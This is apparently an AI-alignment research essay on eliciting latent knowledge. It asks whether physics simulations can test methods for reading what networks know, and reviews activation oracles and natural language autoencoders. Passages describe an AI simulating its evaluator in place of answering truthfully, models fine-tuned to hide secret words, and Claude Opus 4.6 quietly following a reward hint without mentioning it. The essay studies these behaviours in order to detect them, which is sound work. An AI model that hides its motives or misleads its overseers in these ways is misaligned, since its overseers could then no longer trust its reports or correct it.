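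Physics therefore contains real changes of ontology, including the singular limits between some theories, and experimenters can practise on them. They could train a predictor on fast particles, collect labels only from slow ones, and then ask the reporter for a particle's mass at 60% of the speed of light. No single number would be the right translation, so they could score the reporter on whether it gives a warning at about the speed where the candidate translations start to differ. An ordinary linear probe would fail this test because it always returns a number.

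Some concepts might disappear. One reader of Wentworth's post gives the example of a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because they contain Evil people, and that the solution is to replace them with Good ones. An adult can understand this theory and predict what the child will say next, but would not use it to run a country. A very capable AI might likewise understand human concepts without using them.

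Physicists agree on what replaced Newton's concept of mass. If our concept of consent or of a person turned out to depend on a mistaken picture of the world, people might not agree on a replacement, and experiments on particles would not provide one.

### Electrons, actions and self-reference

Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects its concepts to match ours less well when they concern actions and what one can do with things. He expects the match to be worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works.

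Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand." An AI with no equivalent of mental effort may lack this category and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky concedes that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart, but the same worry applies to human values and to corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

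If Yudkowsky is right, physics covers only the easiest part of the problem. Practice on physics may help with questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, but whether the owner would approve of a plan also depends on the owner's mind.

Several readers thought this worry was overstated. One argued that an AI that predicts people well must represent what they value, because their values affect what they do. Representing ideals that people can't express clearly would even improve its predictions, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Another pointed out that a reflective concept can be restated as a fact about the speaker. For example, whether Ann finds something appealing is a fact about Ann, and an observer could learn to predict it without sharing her tastes. Someone also asked whether two people have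 the same problem with each other. The reply was that people's brains share a design, so people should differ much more from AI systems than from each other.

These are good reasons to expect an AI to have our concepts somewhere in its model of people, but weaker reasons to expect it to use them when it evaluates its own plans. The reader who argued from prediction accepts this, and doesn't expect an AI's picture of human values to influence its own values much.

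A small physics experiment could test part of Yudkowsky's prediction. Two networks would each control a sliding mass of 1, one with a motor that can push with a force of 2 and the other with a force of 4. At a speed of 3, the weaker motor needs 1.5 time units to stop the mass and the stronger one needs 0.75. The networks could represent the mass's position in the same way but differ on whether it can be stopped within one time unit. For a reflective concept, researchers could use "motions I predict badly", which would differ between a small network and a large one. They could then measure whether translations between the networks work best for positions, less well for what each can stop, and worst for what each predicts badly.

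### Misleading answers without a motive

A network that predicts how springs move has no reason to mislead anyone, while a future AI with goals of its own might. But the ELK problem would exist even if no AI ever wanted to deceive its overseer. Friedl and colleagues proved that training based only on behaviour can't rule out a simulator of the evaluator, and their proof doesn't involve motives.

They give the example of an AI that learns to judge code from the labels of a human engineer, who makes no mistakes during training. As in the vault, the AI can earn the maximum reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would think. These two policies give different answers only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The researchers call this goal-environment ambiguity, and note that their results also cover systems that only answer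 questions and do not pursue goals in the world. The spring with a camera has the same ambiguity, so physics is a better analogy on this point than it first appears.

A system can be honest but wrong, like a football referee who overrules a correct call after wrongly concluding that the linesmen have taken bribes. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers are the same for a system that is capable enough and has enough information. Developers could therefore reward honesty in such a system by rewarding true answers, but only where they can recognise the truth.

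Real training procedures are biased towards some solutions over others, and that bias might favour the honest system. The paper's stronger result, that an evaluator's learnable mistakes make dishonesty certain, also assumes that the system's answers don't affect the situation they describe, but in the vault, the owner would use the answers to decide which plan to carry out.

The theorem assumes a shared ontology, so it shows that eliciting knowledge is hard even without an ontology mismatch. Solving the translation problem would therefore not be enough. But the theorem doesn't show how much harder a mismatch would make elicitation.

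Deliberate concealment needs separate tests. An experimenter could imitate concealment by training a spring predictor to forecast well while penalising it whenever a probe can read the energy from its activations. Recovering the energy from this predictor would be a harder test of a reading method than any test on an ordinary predictor.

### Models that learned from human writing

The physics networks described so far mostly started from random constants and learned only from simulations. Frontier models start by learning from human writing, which may make them much easier to translate. Researchers can test this by training language models to describe other models' activations in words, a method in use since at least 2024.

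In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer written questions about another model's activations. They used about a million training examples with checkable answers, such as which instructions the other model had received or which words came next. They then tested these "oracles" on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, a kind not included in the oracles' training. Some of these models hinted at a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined activations. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best other method of any kind.

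The oracles also often gave wrong answers, and they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

An oracle can also give good answers without learning anything extra from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, the describing model seemed able to work out everything in the descriptions from the original text alone. Such an oracle is close to a human simulator, because it reports what a well-informed reader would conclude from the input.

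Secret words avoid this problem, since they don't appear in the text. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, used them to test whether an oracle reads a model better after training on that model's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to say it. Perhaps they learned to ignore it because it was in every training example and never helped to answer a question. A reporter trained only on cases where the diamond was safe might likewise learn to ignore the model's information about whether it is safe.

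Oracles need questions with known answers for their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by using two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

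share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(average squared distance from the mean activation)

Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Translating the descriptions into French before reconstruction made little difference, so the two copies were probably not relying on a code hidden in the wording.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that it would be rewarded for an even one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. They replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activations. Odd numbers became much more common. The edit changed only the consequence of giving an even number in the descriptions, so this is fairly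 good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using.

A post titled *how robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the score can't establish that people could express 60–80% of these models' ontologies in words. Before the main training, both copies learn from descriptions written by Claude. The post had Claude write false descriptions instead, trained a system for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with a normal one.

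| Claude's initial descriptions | Variation recovered after training | Claims judged plausible after training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a high reconstruction score. A system that started from only the part of each description about the last word recovered 0.67 of the variation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system for Opus 4.6 recovered less, 0.61, even though its descriptions were much more accurate. 64% of its claims about general themes were judged plausible, though only 24% of those about details were. So a person could read descriptions that score high on reconstruction and still not understand the model.

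This work suggests that the mismatch is fairly small for things people often write about, such as rewards, languages and common words. It provides little evidence about concepts that no human text contains, because researchers could check the descriptions only for secrets and facts they could already put into words. A network trained from scratch on physics may therefore exaggerate the mismatch for everyday concepts, but it may be a better model of what an AI learns from data that no person has described.

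### Why failure counts for more

Most of these differences make physics easier than real oversight. The concepts can usually be described briefly, the network isn't deceptive, and the old variables can often be recovered exactly. A method that can't find the position of a mass on a spring therefore probably won't find the diamond in the vault, though a method that works in physics may still fail at real oversight.

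The size of this asymmetry depends on how often good and bad methods pass. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed methods would work in the vault, and that 95% of these would pass a test on the spring, as would 60% of the other 900.

| Result on the spring | Would work in the vault | Would not work | Share that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Fail | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |

Passing the test raises the chance that a method works only from 10% to 15%, while failing cuts it to 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever good methods rarely fail and bad ones often pass. Passing a harder test would be stronger evidence. If an experimenter added an observer like Bob, a penalty for readable energy and a concept that splits, perhaps only 10% of the bad methods would pass. If 95% of the good ones still passed, about half of the methods that passed would work.

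A pass means even less if the method succeeded by exploiting regularities in the simulation. Roger and colleagues built their vault programs from about a hundred templates. They warn that a technique might rely on patterns that realistic data would not contain, and simulated springs are even more regular than their programs.

Failing the physics test is strong evidence against a method only if good methods would rarely fail it. But a good method can fail because it needs something the test lacks. The technique that learns from disagreements between measurements can't work on a spring with one camera, because there is no second measurement to compare. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders need a model that already uses language, so they can't be applied directly to a small network that outputs positions. Failing there wouldn't show that they would fail on a frontier model.

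The predictor may also be too weak. On the dataset of faulty code, Roger and colleagues' model was poor at predicting which tests would pass and had difficulty learning the true answers, and they blame both problems for the low scores of every technique. A method that fails on a tiny network could also work on a large one, since Mallen and colleagues' methods recovered more of the gap in more capable models.

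Before counting a failure against a method, an experimenter should therefore fit the same kind of reader using the true answers. If that also fails, the predictor may not contain the information, or may store it in a form the reader can't use. If it succeeds, and the method had everything it needed, the failure counts against the method, because the position could be read from the predictor and the method produced something else, such as the camera copier.
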